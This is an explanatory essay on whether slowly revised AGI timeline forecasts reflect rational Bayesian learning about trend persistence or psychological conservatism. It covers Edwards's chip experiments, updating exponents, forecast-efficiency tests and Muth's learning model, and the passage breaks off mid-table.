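# Rational learning about trend persistence and forecaster conservatism in AGI timelines

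## Why a slowly moving forecast has two explanations

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, where AGI roughly means an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. AI researchers, professional forecasters and members of online forecasting platforms publish these forecasts and revise them as AI systems improve, but the revisions are often small even when progress is fast. Psychologists and economists studied how much people change their beliefs in response to new evidence, and whether they change them enough, long before anyone applied the question to AI.

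Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 2043. AI progress speeds up, and three months later the forecast is 2042. Progress stays fast. After a year the forecast is the middle of 2038, and after two years it is early 2035. The forecaster has made eight revisions, all toward earlier dates and none larger than fifteen months.

A forecaster who revises slowly during a surge may be learning how long it will last. The surge could be a temporary burst or the start of a lasting regime in which the faster rate continues, and an early fast quarter looks much the same in both cases. A sensible forecaster therefore revises the forecast a little at first, and further as more quarters pass without a slowdown. But a slow forecaster may instead be giving the evidence less weight than their own beliefs require, which psychologists call conservatism.

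The difference between the two explanations matters to anyone who relies on the forecast. If the forecaster is conservative, an observer can improve the forecast by moving it further in the direction it is already going. If the forecaster is rational, the same correction makes the forecast worse.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the size of the move that a piece of evidence calls for. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

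posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability a person gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Odds are another way to write a probability, so 25% is odds of 1 to 3. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

Suppose the forecaster above starts with a 25% probability that the surge is a lasting regime and a 75% probability that it is a burst. The forecaster expects AGI in 2034 if it is a lasting regime and in 2046 if it is a burst, which gives a probability-weighted date of 2043. The forecaster also thinks the chance of another fast quarter is 90% in a lasting regime and 60% in a burst, since bursts can last a while too.

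The next quarter is fast. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so the odds go from 1:3 to 1.5:3, which is 1:2. The probability of a lasting regime rises from 25% to 33%, and the expected date moves from 2043 to 2042. Every further fast quarter multiplies the odds by 1.5. Eight fast quarters in all yield exactly the series of dates above, and the forecaster, following Bayes' rule throughout, ends with a 90% probability on the lasting regime.

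A second forecaster has the same prior and the same two dates but believes that bursts end quickly, and gives a burst only a 40% chance of another fast quarter. The likelihood ratio is therefore 90/40, or 2.25. One fast quarter should raise the probability of a lasting regime to 43% and bring the date to late 2040, and four should bring it to 2035. But this forecaster updates as if the ratio were 1.5, so the published dates match the Bayesian's every quarter and reach 2035 a year later than the forecaster's beliefs imply. An observer who moves this forecaster's 2042 to late 2040 corrects the forecast, but making the same change to the Bayesian's 2042 would count one quarter's evidence twice.

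The psychologist Ward Edwards described the second forecaster's pattern in a 1968 chapter, *Conservatism in human information processing*. He found that people change their opinions in an orderly way, usually in proportion to what Bayes' rule gives, but that the change is "insufficient in amount". His evidence came from laboratory tasks such as judging which of two bags a handful of chips came from. *The Bayesian brain*, a textbook chapter on such tasks, attributes the shortfall mainly to people reacting too weakly to the likelihood, while they use the prior nearly as they should. Conservatism is revising in the right direction by less than one's own prior and likelihoods require. A person who believes that bursts often run for years and revises as that belief implies may be badly wrong about bursts, but is not conservative.

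### What a rational forecaster can foresee

A forecast revision is the change in a forecast of the same quantity from one date to the next. Economists have long used revisions to check whether forecasters are rational. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster makes it. The revisions of an efficient forecast should be uncorrelated with earlier revisions, because the forecast already includes any available information that could predict the next one. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* uses the same idea to study successive forecasts of the same event. If the forecasters are rational, their adjustments should fluctuate randomly. In almost all of Nordhaus's tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, revisions tended to be followed by others in the same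 direction.

The reasoning behind these tests is a theorem of probability that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, named in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. For a hypothesis H and a possible observation E:

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

A person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Economists say that a Bayesian's beliefs are a martingale, as *Divisible Updating* does. If a fast quarter would make a person more confident in a lasting regime, a slow quarter has to make them less confident. Yudkowsky gives an example of people breaking this rule, from the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. The judges took both an evil life and a good life as proof of guilt, since witches pretend to be virtuous.

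For the Bayesian forecaster at the start of the surge, the balance looks like this:

| Next quarter | Chance | Probability of a lasting regime afterwards | Expected AGI date afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 67.5% | 33.3% | 2042.0 |
| Slow | 32.5% | 7.7% | 2045.1 |
| Weighted average | | 25% | 2043.0 |

The forecaster can predict that the next revision will probably be towards an earlier date, by odds of about two to one. The expected change is still zero, because the less likely move, towards a later date, is about twice as large. A rational person can therefore sometimes foresee which way they will probably move, though many people think this is impossible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith corrected this mistake in a 2023 essay on predictable updating about AI risk. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open a newspaper that will settle it, should be 99% sure of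 becoming more confident. Their expected change in confidence is zero, because the 99% chance of gaining one percentage point is balanced by the 1% chance of losing 99.

Still, as Carlsmith points out, one should never give more than a 50% chance to one's probability later doubling, or more than 10% to its growing tenfold. In the example, the probability of a lasting regime rises from 25% to 90%, a factor of about 3.6, so a rational forecaster could not at the outset have given more than a 28% chance to reaching 90%. On the forecaster's own assumptions, the chance of eight fast quarters in a row was about 12%. In the other 88% of cases, at least one slow quarter would have pushed the date back. Complaints that forecasters moved too slowly tend to come after a surge has lasted, which is the case in which a Bayesian's revisions all point the same way.

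### What was known then and what happened later

A large error does not by itself show that the forecaster misused the evidence. If AGI arrives in 2034, the forecast of 2043 was nine years off, and even the eighth revision was still late. But in the example the forecaster thought the burst three times as likely as the lasting regime when the surge began, and may have had good reason to.

In *News or Noise?*, for example, Mankiw and Shapiro found large errors in the US government's preliminary estimates of gross national product. When the preliminary figure showed no growth over a quarter, one could be only 80% confident that the final figure would lie between −2.8% and +2.8% at an annual rate. But nobody could have forecast the revisions, and Mankiw and Shapiro concluded that the preliminary estimates used the available information efficiently.

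Scorecards of AI forecasts mostly measure the distance between forecast and outcome. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only a little. This is good evidence that the forecasts were too slow, but much weaker evidence of conservatism, because all these people were forecasting the same surge. If each of them had sensibly given it a modest chance of lasting, and it lasted, they would all have erred in the same direction.

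### What an AGI date forecast consists of

A real forecast is a probability distribution over dates, rather than the single date used so far. It gives the chance that AGI arrives by 2030, by 2040 and so on, and the chance that it never arrives. Forecasters usually report the median, the date by which they think the chance has reached 50%. For example, members of the forecasting platform Metaculus answer the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). At one point in 2025, their combined median was July 2032, with a quarter of the probability before the end of November 2027, a quarter after December 2041, and 1.4% beyond 2199.

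The distribution is skewed toward late dates, with the early quartile less than five years before the median and the late quartile more than nine years after it. Members of the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes detailed AI forecasts, have noted the same shape in their own distributions, with a long tail of late dates. The skew affects how to interpret revisions. Conservation of expected evidence holds for a probability, such as the chance of AGI by 2035, and for the average date, but not for the median, which can drift in a foreseeable direction even when the reasoning behind it is sound. For example, someone who gives 60% to 2030 and 40% to 2050 has a median of 2030. If they are about to learn which is right, their median will either stay at 2030 or jump to 2050, so on average they should expect it to move later.

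Some forecasts also come in two parts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that first asked for the probability that most members of its panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. The survey then asked when this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave 80% and 2047. Because the 2050 date is conditional, an expert who gave both median answers would put the probability of AGI by 2050 at 40%, which is half of 80%.

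Forecasts also differ in how they define AGI. In that survey, an AGI has to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks they perform, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It also forecasts an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the same group's November post, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add the Superhuman AI Researcher, the equivalent point for a company's research staff. They expect it in 2027 but put the chance of AI at the level of top experts before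 2028 at only 35% to 65%.

A change in a forecast date is a revision only if the old and new dates are for the same milestone under the same assumptions. When the AI Futures Project moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030, the milestone stayed the same and the change was a revision in this sense. In August 2026 the group announced that its dates would now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, some of its forecasters had made that assumption, and the group had not been clear about it. A forecaster who had been allowing for government slowdowns would move their date earlier on adopting the assumption, without any new evidence about AI.

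### Conservatism is not anchoring

When a forecaster revises too little, people often attribute it to anchoring, and the two ideas do overlap. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They found that when people estimate a quantity, they start from a number at hand and usually adjust too little. In their best-known demonstration, a wheel of fortune supplied the starting number. People who saw it stop at 65 estimated that African countries made up 45% of the United Nations, while people who saw it stop at 10 estimated 25%, even though the wheel was plainly irrelevant to the question.

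A conservative person believes their prior and does respond to evidence. *Conservative Updating* (2021) models the conservative posterior as a weighted average of the prior and the Bayesian posterior. A person who puts a weight of zero on the prior is Bayesian, and one who puts a weight of one on it ignores the evidence. The conservative forecaster above, who went to 33% when Bayes' rule called for 43%, put a weight of about 0.53 on the prior. For any weight below one, evidence that calls for a larger Bayesian update also produces a larger actual update.

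An anchored forecaster stays near a starting number whatever the evidence. The number may be a date in the wording of the question, or one the forecaster once published and is reluctant to abandon. Changing the number will therefore change the forecast even if the evidence stays the same. Correcting a conservative forecast means moving it further in the direction of its last revision, while correcting an anchored one means moving it away from the anchor, which is towards a later date if the anchor was very early.

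To judge a slow AGI forecast, we need to know what the bias is, how large psychologists have found it to be, and how fast a rational forecaster would update when a surge may not last and the evidence is itself doubtful. We can then work out which tests can distinguish the two explanations. There is little point in examining the AI forecasts of 2024 to 2026 before doing so.

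## What Edwards's conservatism is and how it has been measured

Edwards studied conservatism with a task whose correct answer can be calculated. An experimenter has two bags of 1,000 poker chips. One holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and the other 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter tosses a fair coin to choose a bag and draws 12 chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The participant knows all this, but not which bag was chosen, and has to estimate the probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

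A red chip is 7/3 times as probable from the mostly red bag as from the other, so each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3. Each blue chip multiplies them by 3/7 and so cancels one red. That leaves four reds, and the coin toss makes the prior odds 1 to 1:

posterior odds = 1 × (7/3)⁴ ≈ 29.6

The probability that the bag is the mostly red one is therefore about 97%. Edwards reported that a typical participant says between 70% and 80%. Bayes' rule already gives 70% after a single red chip, so a participant who answers 70% has updated on twelve chips only as much as they should have on one.

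### The updating exponent

To compare answers across different bags and samples, researchers need a measure of how far each falls short. Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, gives a simple one, which raises the likelihood ratio to a power:

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)ᶜ

The power c, called the updating exponent, is 1 for a Bayesian, below 1 for a conservative person, and above 1 for someone who overreacts. When the prior odds are 1 to 1, it equals the logarithm of the stated odds divided by the logarithm of the Bayesian odds. If the Bayesian odds are 29.6 to 1, an answer of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, gives an exponent of log 3 / log 29.6, which is about 0.32. Answers of 70% and 80% give exponents of 0.25 and 0.41.

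If each observation is equally informative, the number of observations a person needs to move as far as a Bayesian moves on one is 1 divided by the exponent. Edwards summarized the evidence in 1968 as showing that people need two to five observations, which implies exponents between 0.5 and 0.2. The conservative AGI forecaster described earlier believed that a fast quarter had a likelihood ratio of 2.25 but updated as if it were 1.5. Because 1.5 is the square root of 2.25, that forecaster's exponent is 0.5, and the forecaster needs two fast quarters to move as far as a Bayesian would on one.

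*Conservative Updating* describes the same bias by the weight on the prior, which, unlike the exponent, changes as evidence accumulates. The forecaster's weight on the prior is 0.53 after one fast quarter but only 0.13 after eight, because by then both the Bayesian probability and the forecaster's are close to 100%. Judged by that weight, the forecaster seems to be getting better at updating, although the error in handling each quarter has not changed and the exponent is still 0.5.

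In 1980 the economist David Grether added a separate exponent on the prior odds. An exponent below 1 on the prior is called base-rate neglect, and it can hide conservatism. If a forecaster starts at 25% and sees a quarter's evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, Bayes' rule gives 33%. A forecaster with an exponent of 0.8 on the prior and 0.5 on the evidence arrives at 34%, because neglecting the prior moves them towards 50% by about as much as conservatism holds them back.

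### How conservatism varies with the evidence

Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, ran three experiments that varied the prior, the amount of data, how well each item of data distinguished the two bags, how participants were paid and the scale on which they answered. Participants usually revised their probabilities too little. The shortfall did not depend on the prior and stayed constant as the data accumulated, but it was smaller when each item did less to distinguish the bags.

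Edwards's 1966 report gives the exponents for one group of 12 participants, which make this last result clearer. The two right-hand columns convert them into the probability that a person starting from 50% would state after seeing one chip of the bag's main colour.

| Share of chips in the main colour | Updating exponent | Bayesian answer after one chip | Answer the exponent implies |
|---|---|---|---|
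| 55% | 1.42 | 55% | 57% |
| 70% | 0.52 | 70% | 61% |
| 85% | 0.32 | 85% | 64% |

The Bayesian answers range from 55% to 85%, but the implied answers range only from 57% to 64%. The participants responded to the direction of the evidence but took little account of its strength. That made them very conservative with the informative bags, but they moved too far with the 55% bag.

Individuals differed widely. When six student journalists did a similar task, their average exponents were 0.89, 0.99 and 0.72 for the same three kinds of bag, but individual exponents ranged from 0.27 to 2.27. Phillips and Edwards found that participants came closest to Bayes' rule when they stated odds on a logarithmic scale, and that a payment rule based on the logarithm of the stated probability produced less conservatism than one based on its square. An exponent of 0.32 is therefore typical for one kind of question,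 and can't be used to estimate how much a particular forecaster underreacts.

### Why people revised too little

Psychologists in the 1960s had three main explanations, and each can account for an answer of 75% in the example of the 12 chips.

One explanation for conservatism is that people misperceive the likelihoods. The chance of drawing exactly eight reds in 12 is about 23% from the mostly red bag and 0.8% from the other. Someone who thinks the chances are 15% and 5% is using a likelihood ratio of 3, which correctly leads to an answer of 75%. Another explanation is misaggregation, in which people know how strong the evidence from each chip is but do not combine it properly. The third is response bias, an error in the answer people report. A person may be nearly certain but reluctant to state an extreme number.

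The evidence for misperception was that people's estimates of how often each kind of sample would occur were too flat, with too much probability on unlikely samples and too little on likely ones. *Subjective Sampling Distributions and Conservatism* (1968) describes an experiment that tried to correct this by showing participants samples from the two populations. Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, cites other work in which people's revisions became more accurate as these estimates did. Edwards objected that participants had judged whole samples, which required combining several chips in their heads, so an error in combining the chips would look like an error in perceiving them.

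Lawrence Phillips separated the two in his doctoral research, which Edwards included in the 1966 report. His participants were the six student journalists, who wrote editorials for the University of Michigan's student newspaper. A computer had counted how often each of 30 pairs of letters began or ended a word in their editorials. Phillips first asked them to estimate a likelihood ratio for each pair, meaning how many times more common it was at one end of a word than at the other. He then showed them sequences of ten pairs, each sequence drawn from either the beginnings or the endings of words, and after each pair asked for the odds that the sequence came from beginnings rather than endings.

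The students' likelihood ratios were rough. They had a correlation of about 0.5 with the true ratios at first and 0.6 when the students repeated the task, and five of the six students tended to make them too small. Their odds were much worse, at about a twentieth of the correct odds for sequences of word beginnings and less than a thousandth for sequences of word endings. When Phillips combined the students' likelihood ratios by Bayes' rule, the results were sometimes more extreme than the correct odds and sometimes less. In revising their odds, the students gave almost no weight to most letter pairs and looked out for TH and HE, the beginning and end of the word "the".

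Other researchers found the same gap in simulated military intelligence and in nurses' judgments of a patient's condition after an operation. Edwards concluded that misaggregation was probably the major cause of conservatism. He proposed that people estimate the likelihood ratios and a computer multiply them.

Du Charme thought that neither misperception nor misaggregation explained why stronger evidence produced more conservatism, or why people were nearly Bayesian on the first item in a sequence. A reluctance to give extreme answers explains both, since strong evidence and long sequences call for more extreme answers. To test this, he told 26 students the heights of people drawn from either American men or American women, and asked for the odds on which group they came from. The men's average was 68.2 inches and the women's 63.0. One person of 68.2 inches makes the odds about 7 to 1 in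 favour of men, and a second raises them to about 48 to 1.

The students' revisions were close to Bayes' rule until the odds reached about 10 to 1 and were conservative beyond that. A single very informative height produced conservatism, while several uninformative ones did not. The same height also had less effect when the odds were already high. The likelihood ratio implied by the students' revisions was 1.47 times as large when the odds were low.

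When Du Charme told the students that the prior odds were 100 to 1, they revised correctly almost up to 1,000 to 1. This does not fit a simple dislike of extreme numbers. The students seem to have been reluctant to move far from wherever they started. His results also disagree with Phillips and Edwards's finding that conservatism is constant as data accumulate, perhaps partly because the studies used different kinds of data and ways of answering.

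The three explanations have different consequences for anyone reading a forecast. Only misaggregation is conservatism in the strict sense defined earlier. A person with a response bias has the right belief but publishes a conservative number. An observer can improve both kinds of forecast by moving them further from the prior. Someone who misperceives the likelihoods but combines them correctly is not conservative. In the laboratory they are wrong because the experimenter has told them what is in the bags, but in AGI forecasting they would just have a different view of what the evidence means, and an observer would need a better view to correct them.

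### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Half a century of further experiments mostly confirmed that people revise their beliefs too little. Daniel Benjamin's 2019 review covered some 500 experimental conditions in 21 papers and concluded that "Underinference is by far the dominant direction of bias". He noted that the bias is more severe when the evidence is more diagnostic.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that in every study in the review that gave people one symmetric piece of evidence, such as a single chip from one of the two bags, the evidence pointed to the right answer at least 60% of the time. They also tested much weaker evidence. They recruited 500 people online and showed them one card from a deck that was equally likely to be green or purple. The green deck might have more spades and the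 purple more diamonds, in proportions that ranged from almost even to about 95 to 5.

People overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. They treated the weakest cards as more than twice as informative as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as informative. The change came where a card pointed to the right deck about 64% of the time, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. With S for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the curve that fits the answers is:

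perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

Dividing perceived strength by S gives the updating exponent, which on this curve falls as the evidence gets stronger. Experiments in the 1960s had already shown this pattern on a small scale with the 55% bag, where the exponent was 1.42. In a follow-up experiment, people started from priors of a quarter, a third and a half, and the pattern held. The exponent on the prior was 0.98, so neglect of the prior explained little of the pattern.

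Augenblick and colleagues propose that people can see which way a piece of evidence points but are unsure how strong it is, so they shade their estimate of its strength towards a middling value. This makes them overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. The effect was larger for people whose answers were more erratic, who had less practice at the task, or who scored lower on a short reasoning test, as one would expect if imprecise estimates cause it. Shading an uncertain estimate is reasonable, so although the participants did worse than someone who could work out what the deck implied, they were not necessarily misusing their own beliefs.

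The researchers then looked for the same pattern outside the card task by asking 500 basketball fans how likely a team was to win after particular events in a game. In the first quarter a basket is weak evidence of who will win, but in the last it is strong evidence. The fans overreacted early in the game and underreacted late, switching in the third quarter.

For real markets, they used prices from about 260,000 sporting events and about 20 years of options on the S&P 500 share index as estimates of probabilities. Nobody knows the correct probability in these cases, so they relied on a property of Bayesian beliefs. If the uncertainty in a probability p is defined as p(1 − p), the sum of a Bayesian's squared changes in probability equals, on average, the fall in uncertainty. For example, someone at 25% who is about to learn the truth has an uncertainty of 0.1875, which will fall to zero.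 They have a 25% chance of moving up by 0.75 and a 75% chance of moving down by 0.25, so the average squared change is also 0.1875. Prices that move more than this suggest overreaction, and prices that move less suggest underreaction.

In both kinds of market, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little near the end. In the options market, the switch happened about two weeks before the contract expired. Prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, so this evidence is less direct than the card experiment, but the two agree.

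An AGI forecast made years in advance resembles the early part of these series, where overreaction was the usual error. The card experiment also suggests little conservatism about a single quarter's evidence in the earlier example. On the fitted curve, a fast quarter with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 has an exponent of about 1.1, and one with a ratio of 2.25 has an exponent of about 0.9, both well above the conservative forecaster's 0.5. However, people in the experiment reacted less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength, so a forecaster could still give too little weight to a long run of fast quarters.

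The kind of judgment may matter as well. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people underreact when they infer a hidden state but overreact when they forecast an outcome, and an AGI forecaster has to do both. The model in Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, predicts overreaction when the environment is complex. So the old finding of conservatism in experiments with bags of chips gives little reason to assume that an AGI forecaster who updates slowly is conservative too.

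### Why the laboratory can give a verdict

Psychologists can call an answer of 75% wrong because the experimenter tossed the coin and filled the bags. The coin toss makes the prior 50%, and the contents of the bags give each chip a likelihood ratio of 7/3 or 3/7. A participant who believes the experimenter's description has no reason to use other numbers, so the whole difference between 75% and 97% is error.

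Edwards's 1966 report points out that without such a setup, the verdict is only as reliable as the model behind it. In one experiment it describes, participants had to work out which target enemy bombers were aiming at from where the bombs fell. When the experimenters made the task more complicated, the participants apparently used a simpler model of bombing than the experimenters did. Comparing their answers with Bayes' rule then revealed little about conservatism, because the participants and experimenters disagreed about the likelihoods.

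Conservatism is harder to measure in AGI forecasts than in the bombing task, because nobody knows how often a surge in AI progress lasts, or how probable a given benchmark score would be if AGI were ten years away, and forecasters seldom publish their own estimates of either. In the earlier example, the move from 25% to 33% has an exponent of 1 if the forecaster gave the fast quarter a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and 0.5 if they gave it 2.25. If they gave it only 1.2, the exponent is 2.2, a strong overreaction.

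## How fast a rational forecaster should revise when a surge may not last

During a surge in AI progress, a forecaster's likelihoods depend mainly on how long they think bursts usually last. The forecaster in the earlier example assumed that a burst had a 60% chance of producing another fast quarter. With an explicit model of how bursts end, we can calculate how fast a Bayesian should revise and see which beliefs that speed depends on.

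### When the only evidence is that the surge continues

Suppose that AI progress has just sped up and everyone can see it. The faster rate is either a lasting regime, which does not end, or a burst, which has a 20% chance (its hazard) of ending each quarter if it has not ended already. A forecaster gives the lasting regime a prior probability of 0.30, and expects AGI in 2030 if the faster rate lasts and in 2038 if it does not.

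While the surge goes on, both hypotheses predict the same growth. More precise benchmarks would not help, because the tenth month of a burst looks just like the tenth month of a lasting regime. The only evidence is that the surge has not ended. The chance of getting through another quarter is 1 in a lasting regime and 0.8 in a burst, so each quarter of survival has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.8, or 1.25. After n quarters:

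odds of a lasting regime = (0.30 / 0.70) × 1.25ⁿ

One quarter of the surge raises the probability that it will last from 0.30 to 0.35. Four quarters raise it to 0.51, and eight raise it to 0.72. The mean date is 2038 minus eight years times this probability.

| Quarters the surge has lasted | Probability of a lasting regime | Mean AGI date | Chance the surge ends next quarter | Change in the date if it ends | Change if it continues |
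|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 2035.6 | 14% | 2.4 years later | 4.7 months earlier |
| 1 | 0.35 | 2035.2 | 13% | 2.8 years later | 5.0 months earlier |
| 4 | 0.51 | 2033.9 | 10% | 4.1 years later | 5.3 months earlier |
| 8 | 0.72 | 2032.3 | 6% | 5.7 years later | 4.1 months earlier |

Over two years of unbroken surge, the Bayesian forecaster moves the date by three years and four months, in eight steps of about five months each. If the surge ends, the forecaster rules out the lasting regime and the date returns to 2038 in one step. In every row, the two possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, sum to zero, as conservation of expected evidence requires. At the start, the forecaster gives the surge a 42% chance of lasting eight quarters, compared with about 12% for eight fast quarters in the earlier example.

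Keeping the two dates fixed is a simplification. A longer burst leaves AI further along when it ends, so the date for the burst should come forward as the surge continues. A fuller model would therefore give somewhat faster revisions than those in the table.

If the regime lasts, every forecast in the table is too late, by 5.6 years at the start and 2.3 years after eight quarters. Lewis (1989), in *Changing Beliefs and Systematic Rational Forecast Errors with Evidence from Foreign Exchange*, worked out the general case. In her model, traders know that a quantity's growth rate may have changed, and they update the probability of each rate by Bayes' rule. They forecast the average of the two rates, weighted by those probabilities. If the change is real, they underestimate growth on average until they have learned it, even though they use all the information they have. She estimated that such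 learning could explain about half of the amount by which the market underpredicted the dollar in the early 1980s.

### The mean creeps and the median leaps

The median of a mixture of two regimes can jump while the mean moves gradually. If each hypothesis implies a single date, the median is the date of the more probable one. The forecaster's median therefore stays at 2038 for the first three quarters, while the probability of a lasting regime rises from 0.30 to 0.46. In the fourth quarter the probability passes one half and the median moves to 2030, although the evidence in that quarter is no stronger than in the three before it and the mean moves by just over five months.

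Real forecasts attach a range of dates to each hypothesis, which makes the jump less abrupt. In the last column below, each hypothesis has a normal distribution around its date with a standard deviation of two years.

| Quarters the surge has lasted | Mean date | Median, single dates | Median, spread-out dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2035.6 | 2038 | 2036.9 |
| 1 | 2035.2 | 2038 | 2036.5 |
| 2 | 2034.8 | 2038 | 2036.1 |
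| 3 | 2034.4 | 2038 | 2035.3 |
| 4 | 2033.9 | 2030 | 2033.6 |
| 5 | 2033.5 | 2030 | 2032.4 |
| 8 | 2032.3 | 2030 | 2031.0 |

The median still moves unevenly, coming forward by four months in the first quarter of the surge and by 20 months in the fourth. With a standard deviation of one year, it would come forward by 4.6 years in the fourth quarter. The jump is larger when the two dates are further apart relative to the spread around each, because fewer of the dates in between are then likely under either hypothesis and the median crosses them quickly.

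A rational forecaster can expect such a leap. After three quarters, the forecaster with single dates has a median of 2038 and an 89% chance of moving it to 2030 three months later. But 2038 is still the correct median until the probability of a lasting regime passes one half.

Anyone who judges the speed of revision from published medians can mistake a Bayesian for stubborn in the early quarters and panicked in the fourth. The median across a panel of forecasters has the same problem, because it jumps when the medians of its middle members do. The mean date avoids these jumps, but it is not finite for a forecaster who gives some probability to AGI never arriving. The probability of AGI by a stated year is safer to follow. In the single-date version, the probability of AGI by 2035 equals the probability of a lasting regime, and it rises by about five percentage points a quarter.

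### How much of a surprise to believe

So far everyone could see the surge. In practice a quarter's growth may be high because the underlying rate has risen, or because several laboratories happened to release strong models within a few weeks of each other. The economist John Muth studied this problem in 1960. He treated each observation as the sum of a permanent component, which changes by a random amount each period and keeps the change, and a transitory component, which lasts for one period. Applied to the growth of AI ability, this gives two equations:

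observed growth = underlying rate + transitory shock

next quarter's underlying rate = this quarter's underlying rate + permanent shock

The forecaster sees only the observed growth. With normally distributed shocks, the best estimate of the underlying rate comes from a simple rule:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (observed growth − old estimate)

The expression in brackets is the surprise. K is the gain, the share of a surprise that the forecaster passes into the estimate of the underlying trend. Once the forecaster has a reasonable amount of past data, the gain depends on a single number, q, the variance of the permanent shocks divided by the variance of the transitory ones:

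K = (−q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2

If permanent shocks have a tenth of the variance of transitory ones, q is 0.1 and the gain is 0.27. If the variances are equal, q is 1 and the gain is 0.62. Muth began from a rule of this kind that Milton Friedman had used to estimate people's permanent income, and found when it is optimal. Lang (1987), in *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighted Forecasts*, points out that Wold's 1938 doctoral thesis already contained the result as a special case.

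The formula follows from how uncertain the forecaster is. Koopman (2016), in *Local Level Model*, a set of lecture slides, derives it step by step. Let P be the variance of the forecaster's error about the underlying rate just before a new observation, in units of the transitory variance. A surprise contains both this error and the new transitory shock, and the error accounts for P/(P + 1) of its variance. The forecaster should pass on exactly this share, so it is the gain. After the observation the forecaster's remaining uncertainty is also P/(P + 1), and the next permanent shock then adds q. When the uncertainty has settled down, it is the same from one quarter to the next:

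P = P/(P + 1) + q

Multiplying out gives P² = q(P + 1), so P = (q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2. The gain is P − q, which gives the formula above.

The gain is higher early on, before the forecaster's uncertainty has settled. A forecaster with no past data and a q of 0.1 should fully accept the first observation, then use gains of 0.52, 0.38 and 0.33 on the next three. A small revision is therefore harder to defend from a forecaster who has just begun to follow a trend than from one who has followed it for a decade.

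Suppose that AI ability has been doubling every seven months, or 0.43 doublings a quarter, and that the underlying rate permanently speeds up to a doubling every four months, or 0.75 a quarter. If each quarter's growth then matches the new rate, a forecaster with a gain of 0.27 estimates a doubling time of 5.8 months after one quarter, 4.6 after four and 4.1 after eight. A forecaster with a gain of 0.62 estimates 4.8 months after one quarter and 4.0 after four. Both follow Bayes' rule and differ only in how much of the usual variation in growth they think is permanent.

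Muth also showed that in this model the best forecast for the next period is the best forecast for every later period, because each is an estimate of the permanent component. Someone forecasting a distant date should therefore respond to a good quarter only to the extent that they think the underlying rate has changed.

After a lasting change in the rate, a forecaster with a fixed gain makes the largest revision first. With a gain of 0.27, each later revision is 73% of the size of the one before, whereas in the two-hypothesis model revisions stay at about five months for two years. The models differ even more when a surge ends. The fixed-gain forecaster's estimate drifts back at the same pace at which it rose, because no single observation shows that the old rate has returned.

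Economists estimate the gain from past data, and for US productivity growth they have found low values. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) uses Muth's formula with an annual gain of 0.115 and tries 0.08 and 0.22 as alternatives. A forecaster needs 5.7 years to take in half of a lasting change at a gain of 0.115, 2.8 years at 0.22 and 8.3 years at 0.08. About half a century of data did not narrow the choice much. Edge and colleagues note that the 90% confidence interval for one of the estimates they build on included a gain of zero, at which a forecaster would never revise.

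### Telling a doubling every seven months from one every four

A forecaster may also want to know whether a surge has begun. METR, a research non-profit, measures AI ability by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes human experts. Suppose the time horizon doubles either every seven months or every four, and that each quarter's measured growth is the underlying rate plus an independent, normally distributed error. The two rates differ by 0.32 doublings a quarter.

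The forecaster can tell the two growth rates apart sooner when the error is small compared with the gap between them. If the faster rate is the true one, each quarter's growth adds an average of d²/2 to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, where d is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the error. Moving from a probability of 0.30 to 0.90 requires a combined likelihood ratio of 21, whose logarithm is about 3.04.

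| Standard deviation of the error | Typical likelihood ratio of one quarter | Quarters needed to go from 0.30 to 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the gap | 7.4 | 2 |
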